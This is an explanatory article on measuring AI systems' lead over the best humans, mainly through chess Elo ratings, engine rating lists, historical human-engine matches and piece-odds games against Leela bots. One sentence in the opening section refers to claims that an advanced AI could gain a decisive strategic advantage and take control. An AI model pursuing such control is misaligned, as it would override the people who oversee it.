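# Measuring how far AI systems have passed the best humans: Elo ratings, handicaps, time horizons, computing power and test scales

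## What a shared scale for people and machines must do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems beat every living person at some activities, of which chess and Go are the best known. Ranking a program above the world champion does not show how much better it plays, or what unit could express the difference. Researchers have tried several units: rating points in games, the head start that makes a game even, the computing power behind a program, the length of the tasks it can finish, and scores on tests that both people and machines take.

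The natural reference point is the top human, meaning the best living person, or the best few, at an activity. A system is superhuman at that activity if it is reliably better than the top human under stated conditions, such as a given time limit. The human range is the distance on a scale from a beginner, or an average adult, to the top human. It is the obvious unit for measuring a system's lead over the top human, because it distinguishes a small lead, such as a tenth of the range, from a large one, such as ten times the range.

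The size of the gap matters because people reason about future AI by looking at clever humans. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) points out that the most powerful people are not the best abstract thinkers: "The physicists are not running the world." He argues that power comes from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. Physicists are better evidence about machines if human variation covers most of the possible range of intelligence. If it covers only a small part, the inference is like judging whether height helps in basketball from players who differ by a centimetre. Claims that an advanced system could gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to overcome all opposition and take control) also depend on how much of the range humans cover. Part of Patel's case does not, because he also argues that training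 systems on coding and similar work builds a different skill from the one that wins power.

### How wide is the human range?

The best-known picture of a narrow human range comes from *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The everyday scale of intelligence runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky replaces it with a line that has a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and that continues far to the right. He argues that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that the differences between them are minor tuning compared with what separates either from a chimp. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he objected that Einstein belonged far to the right. Yudkowsky was astonished, though he admits in the same essay that his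 own idea of the right-hand end, with its planet-sized brains, came from science fiction.

If the village idiot and Einstein are very close together on the scale, AI should progress from one to the other very quickly, a prediction we can check against history. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives the example of a system that took ten years to get from mouse to chimp but might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January.

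In board games, however, programs took decades to cross most of the human range, according to *The range of human intelligence* by the forecasting research group AI Impacts. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from a rating of 1300, that of a modest amateur, to the world champion's 2800. Go programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player ever until 1994. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large relative to the space below it, but expressly does not address how far the space above it extends. It also concedes that nearly all its good cases are board games.

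*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) does estimate the space above the best human, using chess Elo ratings, which are fitted to game results so that the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A beginner is rated about 300 and the highest human rating ever is 2882, so the human range is some 2,500 points. Vinding puts the best possible chess machine at around 3600, only about 700 points above the best human. The human range is therefore much longer than the space above it, the reverse of Yudkowsky's line. However, the 3600 figure is a 2020 estimate, and chess is a poor place to look for a large space above humans because nobody can play better than perfectly. Physics and engineering have no such obvious limit, and Vinding offers chess only as one example.

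Much of this dispute arises because Yudkowsky measures differences in brain design, while AI Impacts measures performance and the years of engineering needed to reach it. Small differences in design can go with large differences in performance, as they do among runners, whose bodies are built almost identically. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, calls the inference from similar brains to a narrow range of human intelligence only superficially plausible. AI Impacts explains that breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but this doesn't show that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. Harmful mutations break parts of human brains in every generation. People would therefore vary widely whether or not intelligence beyond the human peak is hard to build, so this variation is weak evidence on that point for either side.

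The same numbers can support both answers, depending on whether we compare them by difference or by ratio. In a forum thread, *Discussion: how broad is the human cognitive spectrum*, a participant cites a 1960s experiment on learning to pick the odd object out of a series. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials, children aged four to six needed 760, and the best humans needed 138. By difference, the children are about as far from the monkeys (710 trials) as from the best humans (622). By ratio, the children beat the monkeys by a factor of about 2, while the best humans beat the children by a factor of 5.5. The comparison also mixes age with talent, so it would not settle much by either measure. The same problem came up on Slate Star Codex with the encephalization quotient, which relates brain size to body size and is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The bigger jump is from mouse to chimp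 by ratio, but from chimp to human by difference.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists have long asked when a difference or a ratio between two measurements is meaningful. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) provides the standard vocabulary for this problem. Three of the types of scale it defines matter for AI.

An ordinal scale fixes only order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but equal intervals on it have no physical meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. A ratio scale, such as length, has equal steps and a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

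Stevens sorted scales by which changes to the numbers lose no information. On an ordinal scale, any change that keeps the order is harmless. Squaring every Mohs number would make a mineral at 4 look four times as hard as one at 2, instead of twice as hard, with no change in either stone. On an interval scale, multiplying every number by one positive constant and adding another is harmless, which is how Celsius becomes Fahrenheit. A rise from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius looks like a doubling. In Fahrenheit the same rise is from 86 to 140, a factor of 1.6. On the Kelvin scale, whose zero is absolute, it is from about 303 to 333, an increase of a tenth.

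"Twice as intelligent" fails in the same way, because a ratio needs a scale with a true zero. Stevens classed intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales, and saw no need to define zero intelligence. Without equal steps, a scale also can't show that one advance was bigger than another.

### Ability minus difficulty

Most of the serious attempts at equal steps share one device. They put a performer's ability and a challenge's difficulty on the same line, take the difference, and turn it into a chance of success with the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that climbs from almost 0 to almost 1:

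chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty the chance is exactly 50%.

Suppose the top human at some kind of problem has an ability of −1 and an AI system has an ability of 2. On a problem of difficulty 0, the human's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^1), or 27%, and the system's is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 88%. These percentages would be very different on an easier or harder problem, even though the two abilities stay the same.

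| Problem | Difficulty | Top human (ability −1) | AI system (ability 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −4 | 95% | 99.8% |
| Middling | 0 | 27% | 88% |
| Hard | 4 | 0.7% | 12% |

The gap in ability is 3 units in every row, but the gap in success rate is less than 5 percentage points on the easy problem, 61 on the middling one and 11 on the hard one. Raw test scores are therefore a poor measure of the gap in ability. The system's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are about 20 times the human's in every row. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of these results, so the zero is arbitrary and the line is at best an interval scale.

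The "difficulty" can also be an opponent's strength or a task's length. Truong and Koyejo (2025) show in *AI Measurement Science* that the simplest model of test-taking and the standard model of paired contests have the same mathematical form, with an opponent's strength in place of a question's difficulty. Elo ratings are a rescaled version of the contest model. For task length, the difficulty is in practice the logarithm of the time a human expert needs for the task. This gives the time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

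### Whether capability has a natural axis

A scale with equal steps in the odds of success still doesn't have equal steps in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes this objection to every popular chart of AI progress. It argues that a measurement depends on two links, one from the score to the trait the test measures and one from that trait to what people care about. Loose links are enough to rank people. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4. But the scores don't show that the first person is 50% better at maths, because the size of a difference carries over only if both links are almost as tight as a physical law. Links that tight are rare. In football, for example, a stopwatch measures running speed on a true ratio scale, but running speed is only one of the things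 that make someone good at football, and the link between the two is loose.

A shared scale works best for games, since being good at chess is very nearly the same as winning at chess. Even there, results are an imperfect measure of skill. The best engines now never lose to a human, however many games they play, and few people would say that this makes them infinitely better at chess. Engines find moves that humans miss, but they stay unbeaten mainly because losing a high-level game takes a clear mistake, and they do not make any.

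That argument doesn't rule out ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also object to ranking, at least for intelligence in general. AI systems combine superhuman ability in some areas with failures that few humans would show, so any overall ranking depends on how much weight each kind of task gets. For every plausible weighting, another equally plausible one gives a very different result.

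The *y-axis* essay gives a partial answer. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of AI models on benchmarks (standard tests for AI), so a single line describes each group fairly well. But the two lines match each other poorly. A scale that works among people, or among models, can therefore fail when it includes both, and a gap between people and AI is much better supported for a stated activity such as chess than for intelligence in general.

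### What to ask of every measure

**Who supplies the human anchor?** An anchor is a fixed reference point, such as a named player, a model or a group of people, that gives a scale its numbers. The choice of anchor can change the result a good deal. Vinding starts the human range in chess at a rating of 300, and AI Impacts starts it at 800. Both have practically the same champion at the top, so the range is about 2,500 points wide for Vinding and 2,000 for AI Impacts. An anchor based on the average person can also shift over time. A participant in the forum thread observes that a typical person a thousand years ago could neither write nor do arithmetic, and that schooling moved the anchor without any change in raw intelligence.

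**Where is the ceiling?** The ceiling is the point above which a measure can no longer tell stronger performers apart. A test's ceiling is full marks, and the easy problem in the table is already close to it. A contest reaches its ceiling when one side wins every game. If a human loses all of 100 games to a program, a gap of 5 units on the logistic curve fits the result and a gap of 50 fits it even better, so the result sets only a minimum for the gap. To estimate the gap, someone has to link the two through players of intermediate strength or give the human a head start.

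**Do equal steps mean equal things?** The spacing on these scales depends on the assumed shape of the curve. According to the *y-axis* essay, other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark results just as well but space the models differently, although the broad trend stays much the same. Some questions also separate strong performers from weak ones more sharply than others, so the same step in ability can change the odds by different amounts on different questions. Elo ratings come closer than most scales to meeting this condition, since 100 extra points should multiply a player's odds by the same factor against any opponent. But Vinding's 2,500 points below the champion and 700 above correspond to multiples of winning odds, and do not show which range covers the greater gain in understanding of chess.

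## Elo ratings and the gap in chess

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, designed the rating system that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses to rank players. What the ratings predict is the expected score, the average number of points per game when a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's, the expected score is

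E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the same logistic curve in a different unit. Every 400 Elo points of rating gap multiply the expected ratio of game points won to lost by ten, so one unit on the previous section's ability line equals about 174 Elo points. At a gap of 800, for example, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, and E is 1/1.01, or about 99%.

| Rating gap | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
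|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 36 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 9.1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.3 |

A player who is 800 points behind therefore scores about one point in 100 games. That could mean one win and 99 losses, or two draws and 98 losses. The formula uses only the total score, so a weaker side that never wins but sometimes draws can still have a finite rating gap. Large gaps are hard to measure. At 1,000 points the weaker side scores about one point in 317 games, so a 100-game match will more often than not end 100–0, which is too one-sided to give a finite estimate of the gap.

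After each game the rating changes by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is the player's actual score, and K sets how fast ratings change. FIDE uses a K of 10 for elite players. If a player rated 2800 meets one rated 2700, the favourite's expected score is 0.64, so a win adds 3.6 points to the favourite's rating, a draw subtracts 1.4 and a loss subtracts 6.4. Ratings stop drifting once results match the predictions.

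If both players have the same K, one gains exactly as many points as the other loses. Game results therefore determine the differences between players' ratings but not their overall level, so a rating is meaningful only within its pool, the set of players connected by games directly or through common opponents.

### The top human and the top engines

The highest-rated human player in December 2026 is Magnus Carlsen of Norway, at 2804. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) reports that this is his lowest rating since November 2010. Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind him, so Carlsen should score 51.7% against either of them.

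Chess programs, usually called engines, have their own rating lists, which volunteers compile by running thousands of games between engines. Stockfish, a free program, is at or near the top of all of them. On the list that Pohl (2026) maintains, the newest version, Stockfish 19, stood at 3905 in November, 1,101 points above Carlsen, but Pohl chose that number himself and calculated every other engine's rating from it. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because, he says, engine chess has had no realistic Elo numbers since engines became superhuman.

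The previous version, Stockfish 18, appears on several lists, so its ratings show how much the choice of list matters. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026), one of the long-running lists, gives its rating on a single processor. SCCT (2026), a hobbyist's list, gives another. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives two more, for variants of chess that rearrange the pieces at the start.

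| List | Kind of chess | Stockfish 18 | Minus Carlsen's 2804 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schüle, CEGT | Ordinary, 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 3612 | 808 |
| SCCT | Ordinary, from chosen openings | 3803 | 999 |
| Banks, Chess324 | 324 rearranged starting positions | 3829 | 1,025 |
| Banks, Fischer Random | Shuffled back row | 4093 | 1,289 |

The ratings given to one program span 481 points. If the lowest is right, Carlsen would score one point in about 106 games against it, compared with about 1,670 games if the highest is right.

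The subtraction in the last column is unreliable mainly because engines and people hardly ever play each other, so the two sets of ratings have no common reference point. Playing conditions also differ. FIDE's main list covers slow games that can last several hours, while many engine games are over in minutes. Hardware affects an engine's strength, and testers account for it in different ways. Banks and his colleagues, for example, adjust the thinking time to match the speed of a particular Intel desktop processor. People also choose their own opening moves, while engine testers often impose an opening for reasons related to draws.

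Even with common hardware and time limits, engines would still gain rating points on these lists by beating other engines. A version that scores 64% against its predecessor earns 100 points, but both may beat every human in every game, and the newer one isn't necessarily 100 points better against people.

### When people and engines shared a pool

The two pools overlapped for a while. In May 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM machine that searched 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½. That score corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, but six games are too few to establish a gap that small. Kasparov lost the last game after an early blunder; a draw would have tied the match and reduced the estimate to zero.

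For the next few years the results depended heavily on the conditions. In 1998 the program Rebel 10 beat Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, by 5 to 3. It won the six faster games 4½–1½ but lost the two at normal tournament speed ½–1½. At Dortmund in 2000 Deep Junior scored 4½ out of 9 against grandmasters, for a performance rating of 2703, the rating that result alone would imply. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, after practicing for several months against a frozen copy of the program. Kasparov drew two matches in 2003, one with Deep Junior and one with a version of Fritz.

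Engines then moved clearly ahead of the best players. In 2005 Hydra, which ran on 64 processors, beat Michael Adams, the world number seven, by 5½ to ½, a score that fits a lead of 417 Elo points. In November of that year Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later Deep Fritz, running on commercially available hardware, beat Kramnik 4–2, which fits a lead of 120 points. One of Kramnik's two losses came when he overlooked a checkmate in one move in an even position, and a draw in that game would have halved the estimate. No major match on equal terms has followed.

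These matches show that engines passed the top human between 1997 and 2006. They are a poor measure of the size of the lead, because each had few games and its own rules. Later results came close to the maximum score, which also makes the lead hard to measure. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4 played a tournament in Buenos Aires on a mobile phone, searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. It won nine games and drew one, for a performance rating of 2898. If it had won all ten, the formula would have given no finite rating.

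The best surviving link between engine and human ratings is the list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which calibrated its ratings in 2000 with games against people. It has since rated newer engines by playing them against others on the list, at tournament time limits on standard hardware, so its ratings still depend on those human games. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) puts Lc0 0.29.0 first at 3610, which is 806 points above Carlsen's current rating and makes it the first program on the list to pass 3600. That figure rests on only 297 games, and errors could have built up over the 23 years since the calibration. Still, a lead of roughly 800 points is better founded than the larger numbers, whose levels are set more by convention.

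Since 2006, people have mostly stopped playing engines on equal terms and have tried handicaps instead, either in pieces, which the next section covers, or in time. The developers of Stockfish 11 estimated in 2020 that their program, running on a four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of his thinking time. If the champion had two hours, the engine would have about seven seconds for the whole game.

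### Ratings from the quality of moves

Another way to compare people with engines doesn't require games between them. A strong engine evaluates a position after the best move it can find and again after the move the player chose. The difference, in fractions of a pawn, is the player's error on that move. This method can rate anyone whose games survive, including players who died long before computers existed.

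Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used this method in 2006 to compare world champions from different eras. They ran the engine Crafty over the champions' title matches and averaged the error per move. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average. Playing simple positions can also lower the average, because they offer fewer chances to go wrong, so Guid and Bratko also estimated the positions' complexity and found that Capablanca's were relatively simple.

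In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011), Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth estimated players' ratings from the quality of their moves. They modelled the chance that a player picks each possible move, given the engine's evaluation of all of them. One parameter represents how small a difference in value the player can detect, and another represents how reliably the player avoids large mistakes. They fitted both to games by players of known Elo rating, in steps of 100 points, which let them estimate a rating from a player's moves. They found little or no rating inflation, meaning that players with a given rating had played at much the same standard for decades.

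A player's rating based on moves can differ widely from their rating based on results. In November 2026 Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan led ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026), which rates players on their moves, with 2898 from 110 games and a margin of about 30 points either way. His Elo rating, which is based on results, was 2778. Denis Lazavik had 2857 on moves and 2636 on results, a difference of 221 points. All of the top ten rate higher on moves than on results, partly because a list sorted by moves favours players whose moves happened to look unusually good. Even so, differences of 50 to 220 points are large compared with the 12 points that separate Carlsen from his nearest rivals.

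The method is circular because it defines the right move as the one the engine prefers. In 2006 Crafty was weaker than the champions it was used to rate, so some of their "errors" may have been Crafty's. Guid and Bratko later repeated the work with stronger engines, and the ranking changed fairly little. Today's engines are so much stronger than any human that the circularity hardly matters for rating people.

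Move quality works well for comparing Carlsen with Capablanca but poorly for comparing Carlsen with Stockfish. If Stockfish were the judge, it would make almost no errors itself, and a better engine would lose marks wherever its moves differed from Stockfish's. The conversion from move quality to Elo points also comes entirely from human games. No human has ever had a rating above 2882, so a reading of 3600 would extend the fitted curve more than 700 points past its last data.

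### Draws near perfect play

Most strong players believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. As two engines approach perfect play, more of their games end in draws, and the rating gap between them shrinks even if one evaluates positions much better than the other. An engine that never loses to another but wins only 2 games in 100 scores 51%, which puts it 7 Elo points ahead.

The share of draws therefore limits the rating gap. If two players draw 73% of their games, the stronger can score at most 63.5%, even by winning all the rest, and can be at most 96 Elo points ahead. If they draw 86%, the maximum is 49 points. The leading engine on SCCT's list drew 73% of its games, and the top two in another of the same hobbyist's contests drew 82% and 86%.

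Testers counter this by starting games from openings that give one side an advantage. Each pair of engines plays the same opening twice, with colours reversed, so that neither benefits overall. In *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), a collection of 243,600 fast games, White won 29.4%, Black won 6.0% and the rest were draws. White's score of 61.7% corresponds to an advantage of 83 points under the Elo formula. That is nearly twice the gain of up to 44 points that Stockfish's developers report for its newest version in the release notes for Stockfish 19.

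The opening rules therefore help to determine how much difference in strength an Elo point represents. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 18 was up to 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17 and won four times as many game pairs as it lost. On SCCT's list the two versions are 3 points apart, 3803 against 3800, with a margin of error of 5. Both results can be right, because the developers quote the largest gain they measured, and SCCT's openings and opponents gave the newer version less chance to show its strength.

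Estimates of the rating of perfect play have the same problem. Vinding's figure for the best possible machine, around 3600, is lower than Stockfish's rating on every list in the table above. Those lists don't share a zero with FIDE's, so this doesn't mean that Stockfish plays better than perfectly. The SSDF figure of 3610 is harder to dismiss, because that list does have a link to human ratings, though a long one, and its leader has already reached Vinding's estimated maximum.

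The game pairs are better evidence that chess engines can still improve. A perfect player would never lose a pair, because it would score at least as well with each color as best play by both sides allows, and those two scores add up to one point out of two. The developers report that Stockfish 19 wins more than three times as many pairs against Stockfish 18 as it loses. Both versions lose some pairs, so neither is perfect, at least from those openings and at that speed.

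Nobody knows how many Elo points separate the top chess engines from perfect play. The gap would depend on the openings, so perfect play has no single rating unless the opening rules are fixed. If Stockfish could still draw 86% of its games against a perfect opponent from the ordinary starting position, it would be at most 49 points below perfect play. From sharp, unbalanced positions, the gap could be several times as large.

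### The engine's lead and the human range

With those reservations, the best engines are rated about 800 to 1,100 points above Carlsen on the lists for ordinary chess. Their lead is between a third and a little over half of the human range, which is 2,000 to 2,500 points depending on the rating given to a novice.

A gap of 800 points also separates Carlsen from a player rated about 2000, a strong amateur who would beat nearly everyone who knows the rules. Carlsen's expected score against the engine is roughly the same as that amateur's against Carlsen. The comparison probably understates how much better the engine plays, because draws compress the top of the scale far more than the middle.

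Chess engines have also made the best human players stronger. The highest rating on record is probably higher than it would have been without engines, because top players learn from them, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) examined 2.8 million decisions by elite players and argue that AI has improved human play instead of supplanting it. The quality of elite decisions rose after engines reached home computers in the 1990s and again with neural networks, most of all among young players. Elo ratings hide part of such an improvement because they compare players only with their contemporaries, so a rise that everyone shares leaves the differences between ratings unchanged.

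Time gives another way of expressing the width of the human range. Chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play at all, by AI Impacts' reckoning, then took about 49 years to become superhuman and another 11 to reach the best performance of 2020. Other activities took less time:

| Activity | Part of the human range | Years for machines to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
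| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

The figure for Go comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), which counts from before 1987 to 2017 and adds only three years from superhuman play to the best program of 2020. The figures for StarCraft, a real-time strategy video game, and for image classification on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, come from AI Impacts (2020).

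The last figure is hard to compare with the others because it runs from an untrained person to a trained one, whereas the chess figure runs from a beginner to beyond the best player who ever lived. The number of years also depends on when the research began, how many people worked on it and how fast computers were improving. A range that AI crossed in three years in the 2010s, with far better hardware and far more researchers, might have taken decades to cross in the 1960s.

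Chess programs kept improving after they reached the level of the world champion, though somewhat more slowly, as one would expect from draw compression. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* records that the leader of the Swedish list had a rating of 1631 in 1984. A program on that list first passed 2900 in June 2006, which makes the average gain 58 points a year. Over the next 17 years, ratings rose by about another 700 points, to Lc0's 3610 in 2023, an average of 42 points a year.

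## Chess with piece odds: how much starting material the gap is worth

The top engines beat people so reliably in even games that the results no longer show how large their lead is. In the 18th and 19th centuries, when people often played chess for money, the stronger player gave odds by starting without a pawn or a piece, so that the weaker player had a real chance. The same method works with engines. Testers can remove material from the engine's side until the match comes out level, then work out how many rating points that material is worth.

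A handicap that makes the match even also measures the gap most precisely, because 100 extra Elo points change the expected score far more near 50% than near 99%.

### What a piece is worth

Most of the published estimates of how many rating points a handicap is worth come from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the chess engine Komodo. In *Human odds games*, koedem (2019) asked a computer-chess forum which handicaps would level a game between players of different ratings. Kaufman gave his best guess for two players whose ratings average 2000 and who have 15 minutes each plus 10 seconds a move. He guessed that a rating gap of 100 points would be offset if the stronger player started without the f-pawn, which stands in front of the king's bishop. Starting without a knight would offset 500 points, and without a rook 700. Giving the weaker player the first move as well would offset another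 100.

Newer estimates of what piece odds are worth come from the volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, the free neural-network engine that led the Swedish list in 2023 under its short name, Lc0. Since 2023 they have run bots that give odds on the chess website Lichess, using versions of the engine. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values the pieces in material points, each worth about 70 Elo points of the bot's performance. Kaufman, who now helps to run the bots, revised his own estimates in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

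| Missing at the start | Kaufman, 2019 (rating points) | Leela Chess Zero, 2024 (material points) | Kaufman, 2025 (f-pawns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-pawn | 100 | – | 1 |
| Knight | 500 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Rook | 700 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Queen | – | 9.0 | 8.0 |

These estimates differ widely. Kaufman valued a knight at five f-pawns in 2019 and at three in 2025. At 70 Elo per point of material, going from knight odds to queen odds lowers the bot's rating by 420 Elo. In Kaufman's own games the same step was worth about 800 Elo, since the players who held him even were typically rated around 1800 at knight odds and around 1000 at queen odds. A likely reason is that the newer estimates describe programs trained to give odds, which lose less strength with each missing piece.

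An extra piece is also worth more rating points when the players are stronger. Strong players seldom give an extra knight back, whereas beginners lose pieces so often that one more or less at the start makes little difference. One member of the forum wrote that he could beat most people without his queen and both rooks. Kaufman's rough rule is to divide the players' average rating by 2000, square the result, and multiply the piece's value in rating points by that number. A knight is then worth 1,125 points between players who average 3000, but only 125 between players who average 1000.

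Slower games favour the player with the extra piece, who has more time to see the traps. Kaufman (2024), in *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match*, estimated that Leela without a knight was an even match for someone rated 2700 in blitz (3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move), 2500 in rapid (15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move) and 2300 in classical chess.

The rook-odds results show an even larger effect. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela without a rook performed at 2909. In classical games at 90+30 against much weaker opposition, it performed at 2321, nearly 600 points lower. Over 60 moves, 3+2 gives each player five minutes and 90+30 gives two hours, so the difference is about 200 points for every tripling of the human's time. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Kaufman, 2025) gave the same figure for the step from 3+2 to 10+5. However, the two groups of opponents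 were very different, so some of the 600 points may not be due to the time control.

### Teaching an engine to play a lost position

Ordinary engines play poorly when they start a whole piece down. Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura two pawns and won 6½–1½, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. At knight odds, its successor Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three matches against grandmasters.

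An ordinary engine looks for the move that does best against the best replies. When it is a knight down, every move loses to those replies, so it picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. How long a move would hold out has little to do with how likely a person is to go wrong after it. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in odds chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating and keeping tension, even if that means giving up another pawn or two.

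The first Leela bot, in November 2023, used an ordinary network with a setting called contempt, which shifts the engine's evaluations to allow for a weaker opponent. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), the search assumed that a 3300-rated Leela was facing a 2800-rated opponent. This approach worked badly at larger odds. When bishops were missing, the network evaluated some positions as if the bishops were still on the board.

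In 2024 the team trained a network specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the training data as knight-odds games between the contempt version and an engine that imitated strong human play. The network could therefore learn which positions such a player tends to lose even with an extra knight, rather than which positions are lost in theory.

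Looking further ahead still made the bots worse. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that a deeper search finds the refutation of every trick, including refutations that a human would miss. The team tested the bots against human-like engines and capped the search at about 20,000 positions a move for knight odds, which takes roughly a second, and at 800 for queen odds. When Leela played a classical match using about a hundredth of its opponent's time, a forum member complained that this was knight odds plus time odds. Kaufman replied that extra time would have hurt Leela.

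Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, largely removed this fault. Leela's search builds a tree of possible continuations and, at every turn, gives more visits to the moves that are working out well for the side to play. With enough visits, it evaluates moves as if the opponent will find the best reply. Joshi kept this search for Leela's own moves but changed it for the opponent's. His version counts how a set number of early visits divide among the opponent's replies, then picks replies at random in those proportions for the rest of the search. If a tempting blunder attracted 30% of the early visits, the simulated opponent keeps making it 30% of the time, however long the search runs.

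Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If we treat these percentages as scores, the best new result is about 365 Elo points above the best ordinary one. The gain against people online was only about 150 points, so the gain against one test opponent overstates how much the method helps against humans.

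### Grandmasters against the bots

| When | Opponent | Odds | Time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 3–7 |
| Autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60+30 | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3+2 | 8½–½ |
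| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | 3+2 | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3+2 | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Early 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 14–20 |

The matches with Navara and Liang come close to a controlled experiment. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) notes that the two men had almost identical ratings and faced the same handicap, but Navara played before the special network existed and Liang played after. At 3+2, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 and Liang 2 out of 10. By the Elo formula, the difference is about 430 points in Leela's favour. This estimate rests on only 16 games, and Navara had prepared by studying 250 of the bot's earlier games, so the true improvement could be much smaller.

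Caruana was ranked second in the world when he lost, Kaufman noted in the forum thread on the Benjamin match. Nakamura's two points out of 16 were a good result, because other top-50 players had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win. Nakamura expected a rook to help him far more than a knight had. According to Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, he was surprised to lose the rook-odds match too, despite having the first move in eight of the 14 games.

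Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, did better with an hour on his clock. He won the first two games, lost one and drew the other five. In the newest contest, Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without the queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish 30 games with a plus score. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong won the prize, and he had a losing record on his first day. Beating the bot took more than 70 moves on average, so adding even one second per move to the clock helped a great deal.

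Between April 2024 and December 2025, Kaufman's estimate of the break-even rating for knight odds in classical chess rose from 2300 to about 2600. Most of the increase seems to have come from better modelling of opponents who make mistakes, rather than from a general gain in chess strength. For the Navara match, the team used its newest network, which was stronger than the older one at ordinary chess, but later concluded that it was weaker at knight odds. The gap measured this way therefore depends on how well the stronger side models the weaker one, as well as on how well each plays.

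It is less clear how specific to humans that knowledge has to be. One forum member argued that the bots play the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, and would probably do worse against other engines. Kaufman disagreed. He considers the bots' most visible habit, avoiding even trades, correct against anyone, because being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. In the team's tests, the odds bots did far better than normal engines when playing against programs trained on human games, and he thinks they would keep a smaller advantage against conventional engines. He also saw little difference between giving odds to a human rated 2500 and to an imitation of the same strength. Knowing roughly how players of a given strength go wrong therefore seems to be enough. The knowledge would be useless against a perfect opponent, since a side that starts a knight down should lose.

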